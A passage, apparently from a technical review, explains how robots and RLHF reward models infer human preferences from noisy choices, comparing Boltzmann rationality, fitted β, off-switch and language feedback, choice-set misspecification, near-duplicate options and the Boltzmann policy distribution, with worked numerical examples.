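up to a fixed numerical factor. If the true β is 10% above the assumed one, the squared term is 0.01, and at 20% it is 0.04. Small errors in β are therefore cheap, and for small errors the bound is much the same in both directions. This may look inconsistent with the point that rescaling a reward leaves the best action alone. But Villin and colleagues score a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the machine follows the soft policy for the reward it has inferred. A reward of the wrong size makes that policy too random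 or not random enough.

### What a fitted β can absorb

The simulated people described so far followed the Boltzmann rule. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three systematic biases. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, "extremal" people gave too much weight to the most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Each applied the Boltzmann rule, with β = 1, to these distorted values.

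Fitting β helped with the myopic and extremal biases. When demonstrators were both myopic and extremal, regret fell from 0.37 with β = 1 to 0.11 with a fitted β, compared with 0.05 for an observer with an exact model of the biases. A lower β makes the observer treat biased choices as weaker evidence about the reward, though it doesn't describe either bias. Fitting β didn't help with optimistic demonstrators.

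The failures were of two kinds. An optimist's best-fitting β changed from one reward function to the next, so a value fitted during calibration worked poorly afterwards, and under extreme optimism no candidate reward function reproduced the behaviour well. Under extreme myopia, the Boltzmann rule could fit the behaviour closely, but about equally well with any of the candidate reward functions. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the observer has found what the person wants.

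Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven participants, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on a screen. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, because the game ran at six steps a second and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. The researchers tested each reward function with a β fitted on the other four. The fitted β worked better than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a robot that chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people is a very small sample, but the gain came on the task where people made the most mistakes, as the simulations would lead us to expect.

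Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is the weak point of their method. It requires giving people a reward function and trusting them to pursue it. Someone's β while collecting points on coloured tiles may also be a poor guide to their β when they choose a flat. Ghosal and colleagues mention that one could instead fit β while averaging over unknown reward functions, but then the scale confound returns, and the estimate depends on the prior for the size of the reward.

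### A low β as a warning

A fitted β reflects whatever the rest of the model leaves out, including things the person cares about. Suppose Ana chooses her route by whether it is raining, but the observer's candidate reward functions include only minutes and bread. Her choices will look unrelated to either, so the best-fitting β will be close to zero even though she never makes a mistake.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this into a test. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down so that it carries a cup closer to the table, but height above the table is not among the features that the robot's reward function can use. A robot with a fixed β would treat the push as evidence for whichever available reward function fits it least badly. Their robot instead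 keeps a joint belief over reward functions and values of β. If some reward function explains the push, the belief moves towards that function and a high β. If none does, β comes out low for all of them. The robot then learns little from the push, and it has a sign that something is missing. (This needs a reward of fixed size, since otherwise a low β and a small reward are the same thing.)

A low β is an ambiguous sign, because a careless person produces one too. Bobu and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which the robot finds a reward function that fits fairly well and treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise. This happens more easily with a more flexible reward model, and only a larger and more varied set of inputs will reveal the error.

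### Different people, different features

One response to the ambiguity is to let β vary, most obviously from person to person, so that a low value points to something more specific. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite several earlier methods that allow for differences between annotators. But the scale confound then applies to each person separately. If Ana's neighbour Ben faces the same two routes and takes the high street on only 73% of evenings, he may be half as careful as Ana, or just as careful but value a loaf at 5 instead of 6. The observer can tell these apart from that choice alone only by assuming that Ana and Ben want the same things, which is reasonable for people marking the same exam but less so for people buying bread.

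Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each *feature* its own β. In their model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp(Σ β_i × w_i × f_i)

where f_i is the amount of feature i in the trajectory, w_i is how much the person values it, and β_i is how well the person attended to it. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at all sorts of distances. Either they don't care about the laptop (w_i = 0) or they had no attention left for it (β_i = 0). Both give the same product, so no number of such demonstrations will tell the two apart.

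Merker and colleagues' solution is to have the robot ask for more demonstrations. Features that people control tend to vary little between demonstrations, so the robot looks for features that vary a lot. It compares each feature's variation with simulations in which the demonstrator did or did not pursue that feature. It can also use a language model to discard features that people are unlikely to care about. The robot then names the uncertain feature in its request, and gives that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old.

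In simulations with a robot arm and ten initial demonstrations, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random. In a study with a real arm and 12 people, demonstrations raised the normalised reward by 0.021 when people were told which feature the robot was unsure about, and lowered it by 0.018 when they had no guidance. Showing people the robot's current behaviour first lowered it by a similar amount, 0.016. The effect is small, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether asking about that feature helps but not whether the robot can identify it.

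### A β for each judgement

Horter and colleagues go further and give every single judgement its own β. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from those comparisons, and a language model then learns to produce answers that score well. For each comparison they set

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

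where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). D is a language model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a cognitive bias influenced the judgement, θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With the values they used on their larger dataset, θ = 0.4 and k = 30, a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05. The formula therefore works almost like a switch that keeps or discards each judgement.

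Horter and colleagues tested it on two sets of questions that people tend to get wrong in known ways. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. A famous question of this kind describes Linda, a former activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more likely than the first. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. All the labels came from simulated annotators, who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

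On CogBias, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Afterwards the results depended on the mix of labels and on β:

| Correct to biased labels | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, β varied by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1:3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1:5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU the figures at 1:3 were about 10% and 49.2%, but with only 21 test questions the improvement over the untrained model was not significant. Setting β to a constant 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than setting it to 1 on either dataset. The scale confound explains this, since a constant β mainly rescales the learned rewards and leaves their order unchanged.

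Lowering β can discount a biased judgement, but it can't reverse the bias. Take one question with one correct label and three biased ones, and let g be the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the biased answer. The reward model picks the g that minimises

−log logistic(β_c × g) − 3 × log logistic(−β_b × g)

where β_c and β_b belong to the correct and the biased labels. The slope of this expression at g = 0 is (3β_b − β_c)/2, so g comes out positive only if β_c is more than three times β_b. If all four annotators gave the biased answer, no positive β would help. The model would learn the bias, or at β = 0 it would learn nothing from the question. Treating a biased answer as evidence *for* the other one would take a negative β, which the formula never produces. A reward model can carry lessons over from similar questions, but somebody has to have answered some of those correctly.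 In the 1:3 experiment somebody always had, because every question came with one correct label.

An ablation on BRU fits this account. Horter and colleagues set β by how tempting the question was, regardless of which answer the annotator had picked, so correct and biased labels got the same discount. The model then gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with β = 1.

The method therefore depends on the language model judge that supplies D. On CogBias, results improved by over 80 percentage points on all 21 biases that the judge could spot more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where its accuracy was below 55%. When a question has only two answers, identifying the biased one also identifies the correct one, so much of the improvement comes from the judge rather than the annotators.

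That is acceptable for the Linda problem, which has a right answer. Many of the preferences that RLHF collects have no right answer, and a judge that mistakes an unusual taste for a bias will delete it from the data. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. But those experiments establish that a kind of error exists, and the language model still determines whether a particular person has made it.

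## How can corrections, words and the off switch be read as choices?

Demonstrations and comparisons fit the Boltzmann rule easily, because the person chooses behaviour that the reward function scores. But people also shove robots, shout at them and switch them off, and the reward function doesn't score those actions. Jeon and colleagues proposed reward-rational implicit choice, which applies the same rule to all of this feedback.

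Besides the choice set C, the designer has to supply a grounding ψ, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The probability that the person gives feedback c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

If an option could stand for several behaviours, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
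|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Any possible trajectory | That trajectory |
| Correction | Any push on the robot | The planned trajectory, bent to follow the push |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or finishing the planned trajectory |
| Language | Any sentence in use for the task | A random trajectory among those that fit the sentence |
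| Proxy reward | Any reward function the designer might have written | The robot's behaviour under it in the training environment |
| Praise or blame | Praise or blame | What the robot did (praise), or what the person expected it to do (blame) |
| State of the world | Any state the world could be in | A random past that ends in that state |

The choice is implicit when nobody shows the person the options. The set of options can then be too large to list, such as every route through a building, but the designer has to guess what it contains. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm down by 10 cm. If the person was choosing among all possible pushes, the robot can learn that 10 cm was better than 5 or 20. Jeon and colleagues also describe a variant in which the only options are the old trajectory and the new one, so the robot learns from the same push only that the new one is better.

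The designer also has to guess the grounding. If the robot read a push as a change at a single instant, the new trajectory would have a spike, and the robot would infer that the person wanted the jerk. Jeon and colleagues instead spread the push smoothly along the trajectory and keep both ends fixed. They base their grounding for blame on experiments in which people assigned praise and blame by comparing the performance with what they had expected. The robot may never observe those expectations, so the designer has to supply them as well.

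### Pressing the switch, or not

Suppose Ana's household robot is about to carry soup across a white rug. Continuing is worth −2 to her and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, she presses the off switch with probability

exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 0.88

The robot does not know how Ana feels about the rug, and thinks it equally likely that continuing is worth −2 or +2 to her. In the second case she would press the switch only 12% of the time. So if she presses it, the probability that continuing was worth −2 rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and if she watches and does nothing, it falls to 0.12. Doing nothing is as informative as pressing, provided that she had the choice. If Ana was asleep upstairs, her choice set contained only one option, and a robot that assumes two will mistake her silence for approval. (Whether the robot should let her switch it off is a separate question from what it should learn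 when she does.)

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a stop is evidence only about the features of the trajectory the robot was on. Ana's press can show that she dislikes soup on the rug, but not how she feels about the cat asleep on another route. The grounding also assumes that a machine stays where it is when switched off, which is true of a robot on wheels but not of a drone.

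### What the speaker could have said

Treating a sentence as a choice changes what it means to the listener. Suppose a robot beside a lake can stay where it is, walk round the lake or wade across, and someone tells it to keep out of the water. The speaker is equally likely to want it to stay or to walk round. The behaviour they want is worth 4 to them, and any other is worth 0. Read literally, the sentence leaves the odds even, because both behaviours comply with it.

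Now suppose the speaker could also have said "Stay there". To someone who wants the robot to stay, this is worth 4, while "Keep out of the water" is worth only 2 because it leaves an even chance that the robot will walk off. With β = 1, this speaker says "Keep out of the water" 12% of the time, while someone who wants the robot to walk round says it 88% of the time. Hearing it therefore raises the probability that the speaker wants the robot to walk round from 0.5 to 0.88.

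Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic. The formula produces it without a special rule for language, because the sum in the denominator includes the sentences the speaker could have said but didn't. The result depends heavily on which alternatives are included. If the speaker could also have said "Walk round", both kinds of speaker had a more precise sentence available, and the probability goes back to 0.5.

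Jeon and colleagues say their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic reasoning in cognitive science. The two have the same structure, but Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to talk so AI will learn* that speakers in the rational speech acts model typically try to be informative, whereas a reward-rational speaker tries to get the listener to behave well. A speaker who cares only about the listener's behaviour might say something false if that got the desired result.

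Sumers and colleagues also allow for speakers who care about what the listener does later. In their model, the listener picks mushrooms H times after hearing the speaker, and an utterance is worth

(1/H) × its value for the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × its average value for future choices

In simulations, a speaker with a short horizon did best with instructions ("take the spotted red one"), while one with a long horizon did best with descriptions ("blue ones are bad"). A listener who knows the speaker's horizon can use it to infer more about the speaker's reward function. However, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) reports that a listener who assumes too long a horizon generalises too far and does worse than one who takes the words literally. Inferring the horizon along with the rewards avoids this but leads to more cautious conclusions.

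Grounding words in trajectories also discards some of the information in them. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" pick out the same flight, so the formula gives both phrases the same probability under every reward function, and the customer's choice between them carries no information. A human travel agent would conclude that the airline mattered more than the price.

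Lin and colleagues fix this by assuming that speakers partly pick out an action and partly describe their preferences directly. They tested the model on a flight-booking game in which people had to convey assigned preferences to a partner. The model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treat language only as a description of actions.

### Written rewards and unbroken vases

An engineer who writes down a reward function is also making a choice. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function, which it calls a proxy, as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that the engineer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the environments the engineer had in mind.

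In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so the engineer never thinks about lava. The engineer is equally likely to write this proxy whether the true reward function penalises lava heavily or not at all, because no lava appears in training and the robot's behaviour there earns the same reward either way. The proxy therefore gives no information about the true reward for lava, whatever value it assigns, and a robot that took it literally would drive straight across the lava.

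Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava, because a robot that maximises expected reward follows the average reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions, and on test maps with 5% lava it entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy reward literally. The method also helped in a harder version with no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of the terrain. It helped much less there when the proxy relied on a classifier trained without examples of lava. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

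The method assumes that the engineer's errors are independent random slips, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may make systematic ones. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) relies more heavily on the same assumption, because it has the engineer write a separate proxy for each environment and combines the proxies as independent evidence. An engineer who always underestimates the danger of wet floors will repeat that mistake in every proxy.

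*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) goes further and uses evidence that nobody meant to give. If a robot enters a room where someone has been walking about and finds a vase intact in the middle, that person probably took care to avoid it. The method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state, using the soft policy as the human model. To fit this into their framework, Jeon and colleagues had to average the rewards of those pasts instead. In small grid worlds, the robot learned to walk round vases, and it learned from two apples in a basket that it should pick more.

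The inference failed in one room where the person had no reason to go near the vase. The vase stood on the robot's route, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where the person had started, it avoided the vase, because it then considered routes on which the person might have broken it. The robot can also go wrong by assuming too long a past. If it thinks the person had 100 time steps in which to pick apples, two apples suggest that they hardly wanted any. If the person actually had no time to fill a basket, the robot has wrongly included a full basket among their options. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the air but did not put it there, so the method could not infer that preference.

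Their algorithm has to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exhaustive search with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. This method could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state of an agent that had mastered it.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

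Once every kind of feedback has a likelihood, combining them is simple. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, their probabilities multiply:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β. When Ana pressed the off switch, the odds that she minded about the rug went from even to about 7 to 1. If she later watches two videos and prefers the one in which the robot goes round the rug, the odds rise to about 55 to 1, assuming the same difference in value and the same β.

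Jeon and colleagues tested the combination on a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate reward functions. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments ruled out many of them, but some of the rest still produced bad behaviour in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced the right behaviour in all four environments.

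A robot can use the same likelihoods to request the kind of feedback it expects to be most informative. In grid experiments with 50 simulated reward functions, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were best later. A demonstration from a perfect chooser rules out many reward functions at once, but it doesn't show how the rejected trajectories rank against each other. A comparison between two of them provides some of that missing information.

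Larian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by measuring how much of the space of reward functions remained possible after each kind of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest region after five queries, but with unlimited data comparisons left the smallest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Both results assume that people choose perfectly, which explains why they differ from Ghosal and colleagues' finding that comparisons are more informative from the start when people are careless.

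Feedback from a single environment may not be enough to identify a person's reward function, even if it is unlimited and of every kind. If every carpeted corridor in a building is also quiet, no push, sentence or comparison about routes through that building can show whether someone likes the carpet or the quiet. Larian and colleagues proved this in general and designed an algorithm that first chooses informative environments and then chooses feedback within them. In two sets of simulated grids, the reward functions it produced worked perfectly or almost perfectly in layouts the learner had never seen, while those learned from feedback spread evenly over environments did worse. However, the algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the true reward function.

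The benefit of combining feedback is less clear in larger tasks. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including running robots and motorway driving. The other kinds often did as well as comparisons or better, and descriptions of groups of similar situations generally did best. The researchers then averaged the six learned reward models, a cruder method than multiplying likelihoods. The average matched the best single kind of feedback in one running task but did no better than a typical single kind in a walking task. All the feedback came from known rewards or trained agents with added noise, so the experiment did not test whether the assumed choice sets and groundings fit real people.

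*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) interprets many kinds of feedback as rankings instead. The designer still needs a choice set, because they must decide which behaviours rank below the one the person gave.

### When the kind of feedback is itself a choice

Multiplying the probabilities ignores the evidence in which kind of feedback the person chose to give. If Ana can either press the off switch or push the robot on to a different route, pressing the switch suggests that she thought the other route was poor. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback the meta-choice and apply the Boltzmann rule to it as well, with a separate rationality parameter β₀. The value of each kind of feedback in this rule is the average reward of what the person would do with it.

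Suppose Ana has decided to intervene and can either press the off switch or give the robot a push that would send it round by the hall. With β₀ = 1, if the hall route is worth 3 to her and stopping is worth 0, she presses the switch 5% of the time. If the hall route is worth −3, she presses it 95% of the time. Her press therefore favors −3 over 3 by about 20 to 1, which is evidence that she dislikes the hall route, although the robot was not planning to take it.

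In simulations, a robot learned more when it used the meta-choice than when it ignored it. For example, when every available correction led through lava, the robot became more confident that lava was bad if the person pressed the off switch. But if the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was not random drew badly wrong conclusions. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping that assumption when people seem poor at choosing which kind of feedback to give.

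People may also choose a kind of feedback for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one study found that people preferred to re-rank trajectories when a robot had many possible actions, and to adjust a trajectory slightly when the task was complex. Ana may press the switch because it is within reach, or because she doesn't know that the robot responds to pushes. Jeon and colleagues suggest including the person's effort in the model, though the designer would then have to estimate that effort too.

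### When the assumed options are wrong

A designer can describe almost any behaviour as a reward-rational choice by picking a suitable choice set and grounding, although Jeon and colleagues accept that some kinds of feedback will not fit. The framework therefore yields no predictions about people until someone specifies the choice set and grounding.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examined what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In their opening example, a shop sells a cheap pack of peanuts and an expensive one with fewer peanuts and flashy packaging. The shopper notices only the expensive pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts. Suppose β = 1 and the robot considers two hypotheses, each favouring a different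 pack by a reward of 2. Starting from even odds, one purchase moves the robot to about 7 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, and three purchases move it to about 400 to 1. The robot should infer nothing from these purchases, because the shopper had only one option each time.

Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by whether the person considered the best option and by whether the robot's assumed set is too small, too large or only partly overlaps with the real one. They simulated each class in 24 cases, with demonstrations on grids that contained lava. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the right choice set, so negative regret means the error helped.

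| Did the person consider the best option? | Robot's assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other exactly because swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret, provided the person would give the same feedback from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the expected regret is zero when both orders are equally likely.

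The first question matters most because it determines whether the robot is right about options the person never considered. If the person found the best option in the robot's set, the robot correctly concludes that it is better than all the others, including those the person never compared it with. If the person overlooked the best option, the robot wrongly concludes that they rejected it.

The last row includes the worst cases. In one, the person had two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route, but all the other routes in it were shorter and had less lava. The robot concluded that the person liked lava and long walks, when in fact the person disliked both. The largest regret in this class was 24.7, and a few such cases account for most of the class's high average. The same reversal can happen when the person had only one option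 and the robot's set is simply too large, as in the peanuts example.

Most of these choice sets were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tried one based on a plausible human habit. Their simulated person took "goal" to mean "end" and considered only routes that ended at the goal. This person demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, because the reward for reaching it did not make up for crossing the lava.

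Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to err towards a large choice set, since this makes the worst class less likely. That is sensible if people usually notice their best option. If they often overlook it, a larger set gives the robot more good options that it could wrongly infer they rejected. A larger set also removes a useful warning. When the set is small, people will sometimes choose something outside it, and the robot can then fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots could also look for unrealistic combinations of feedback and choice set, and check with the person. Asking the shopper about the cheaper pack would settle the matter, but the purchase would not prompt the robot to ask, because a taste for flashy packaging fully explains it.

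## What if options are near-copies or the same mistake repeats?

A robot that knows exactly which options a person considered can still infer the wrong reward if several of them are nearly the same. The Boltzmann rule assumes, often wrongly, that noise is separate for each option and fresh for each choice. It therefore predicts that two copies of an option will together attract more choices than one, and that a person's past mistakes don't help predict later ones.

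### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a traveller takes the car half the time and a blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. A traveller who doesn't care about colour will still take the car half the time, and each bus a quarter of the time. Luce's axiom rules this out. The car and the blue bus were equally likely before, so they must stay equally likely. The red bus is as good as the blue one, so all three get a probability of 1/3. With buses in ten colours, the car's share would drop to 1/11.

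This is Debreu's objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Blavatskyy (2024) notes in *Debreu's choice model* that Debreu's own example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony under two different conductors.

With Gumbel noise and β = 1, two buses together are as attractive as a single bus worth log 2, or 0.69, more, because the second bus gives the traveller another chance of a high noise value. But most of what makes a bus appealing on a given morning, such as rain or a lack of parking, affects both buses equally. If a traveller who is indifferent between car and bus takes the car 50% of the time and each bus 25%, an observer who assumes separate noise will wrongly conclude that the traveller values the car 0.69 more than a bus. With ten colours of bus, the error grows to 2.3.

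*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) modifies Luce's rule by applying it to attributes first. The traveller chooses between "car" and "bus" by Luce's formula, and then chooses among the options that have that attribute. This also handles options that overlap only partly. In one example, a big airline flies to two cities, and two smaller airlines fly to one city each. A traveller who likes the cities equally and doesn't care about the airline picks the big airline over either small one 3/4 of the time. Given those pairwise choices, Luce's rule predicts that the big airline will get 3/5 of the choices when all three are available. The attribute rule predicts 1/2, since the traveller first picks a city and then one of the two airlines that fly there.

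### Paths round an obstacle

Near-copies are common in robotics, because shifting a path by a centimetre gives another path. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left by one path, or on the right by any of three almost identical paths. All four paths are equally good, so the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of 1/4 and predicts that the person will pass on the right three times out of four. This prediction depends on how finely the designer divides up the space, which has nothing to do with the person.

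Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model that discounts options for being similar to others. (LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".) The probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β × r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

where the sum, or in a continuous space an integral, runs over all the trajectories ξ′ available, including ξ itself. The function s measures how similar two trajectories are in their features, such as distance from the obstacle. Here we can let it run from 1 for identical trajectories to 0 for unrelated ones. The path on the left resembles only itself, so we divide its exponential by 1. Each path on the right resembles all three on that side, so we divide by about 3. The left path then gets 1/2 and each of the others gets 1/6. If the paths on the right were only half similar to each other, we would divide by 2, and the left path would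 get 0.4.

Because the similarity term doesn't depend on the reward, LESS is a case of Ortega and Braun's formula in which the starting probabilities p0 are spread evenly over kinds of path instead of over individual paths.

The correction affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. Suppose the person prefers one side, which is worth 1 to them while the other is worth 0, and the robot starts out undecided about which side it is. With β = 1, one demonstration moves its belief as follows:

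| Near-identical paths on the right | Boltzmann: belief in "prefers left" after a pass on the left | Boltzmann: belief in "prefers right" after a pass on the right | LESS: either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

With a hundred paths on the right, a robot that uses the Boltzmann rule learns almost nothing when the person passes on that side, because the rule predicts a pass on the right whatever the person wants.

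Bobu and colleagues compared both models with people's choices and found that LESS predicted the observed proportions more accurately than the Boltzmann rule did.

The designer has to choose how LESS measures similarity. Gul and colleagues warn that physical likeness is a poor guide, because what counts as a duplicate depends on what the person cares about. To someone who likes red buses, a red bus and a blue bus are different options. If the features leave out something the person cares about, such as the distance to a sleeping cat, LESS will treat quite different paths as copies. If they include something irrelevant, LESS will treat copies as different options, which is the problem it was meant to fix.

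### Near-copies in chatbot training

RLHF normally fits the same exponential rule to people's choices between answers, and chatbots often produce near-copies. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested the effect in *RLHF and IIA* with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who preferred an informative answer about 70% of the time. When each question came with one answer of each type, the trained reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each came with one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%.

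The arithmetic is the same as with the buses. The 70% who want an informative answer split three ways, so each informative answer gets about 23% of the choices while the short answer gets 30%. A reward model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives will score the short answer higher, although most people like it less.

Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method of comparing two answers at a time. But near-copies can still change the ranking if people disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, build on an earlier result that the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the dataset. Suppose an answer about art beats both a romantic answer and one about food 60% of the time, and the romantic answer beats the food answer 90% of the time. The romantic answer comes top because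 it wins 65% of its comparisons on average, while the art answer wins 60%. If two near-copies of the romantic answer are added, it wins only half of its comparisons with them, so its average drops to 57.5%. The art answer still wins 60% and now comes top, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Something similar happened in their case study, where a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator with different tastes. Romance got the highest reward at first, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies to the data. Their remedy, which resembles LESS, weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so an answer and its copy split one weight between them. With these weights, adding the copies hardly changed the rewards. The study used one prompt and simulated annotators,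 and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how common the problem is in practice.

Comparisons between pairs also can't show which answers people treat as copies. If a traveller is indifferent between the car, the blue bus and the red bus, every pair splits 50–50, whether or not the buses are duplicates. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for Gaussian noise that options can share. With three or more options, infinitely many patterns of shared noise fit the same data on pairs equally well. Asking people to pick the best of three is enough to identify the pattern. But Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that if the model still assumes independent noise, choices among three or more answers can give worse results than pairs.

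### The same wrong turn every day

The Boltzmann rule also fails to anticipate repeated mistakes, because it treats a person's choices at different times as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Most people would expect the commuter to take route A again on the fifth day. An observer who knows the commuter's reward function and uses the Boltzmann rule will instead predict route B, with the same confidence as on the first day, because once the reward is known, past behaviour doesn't change the prediction.

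Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is to apply the exponential to whole policies. In the Boltzmann policy distribution, a person draws a policy π with probability

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward to expect from following π. The person then keeps to that policy. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but anyone who draws a slightly bad one will make the same mistakes repeatedly. The observer starts with this distribution as a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action.

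Suppose the observer knows that a loaf is worth 6 to Ana. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives her a 12% chance of taking the park path on any evening, whatever she did before. To apply the policy distribution to the same choice, we let J be her average reward for one evening. A further setting controls how much she varies from day to day, and the value that Laidlaw and Dragan used in their experiments favours people who vary little. With that value, her chance of taking the park path starts at 20% and rises to 71% after one evening in the park and 93% after four.

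The difference matters even more when the reward is unknown. Suppose the loaf is worth either 6 or 2 to Ana, and the park is the better route only if it is worth 2. Under the Boltzmann rule, each walk through the park multiplies the odds on the lower value by about 7, so four walks multiply them by about 3,000. But if Ana settled on a route once and has followed it ever since, four walks, or even a year of them, reflect a single choice and multiply the odds by only 7. To learn more, the observer would need to see her make other choices that involve bread. If Ana really doesn't want bread, an observer who assumes she chose only once will take longer to find out.

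### Cooking with a partner

The policy distribution is hard to compute because it covers every possible policy. Laidlaw and Dragan approximated it with a neural network that takes a list of random numbers as an extra input, so that each list produces a different policy. They trained the network to produce policies that earn a high reward but differ from each other. The training used only the reward function and a simulator, with no human data.

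The model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. It had to predict each player's next action from what the player had done so far, in games of about three minutes on three kitchen layouts. The Boltzmann rule predicted no better than chance on any layout. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate a separate set of human games.

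Most of the recorded actions behind these results were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can score well by predicting that players will stand still. Laidlaw and Dragan found that a version with no information about the reward also seemed to do well, mostly for this reason. When they left out the "stay" actions, the Boltzmann rule did better, but the policy distribution still beat it, and the imitation model was slightly more accurate than the policy distribution.

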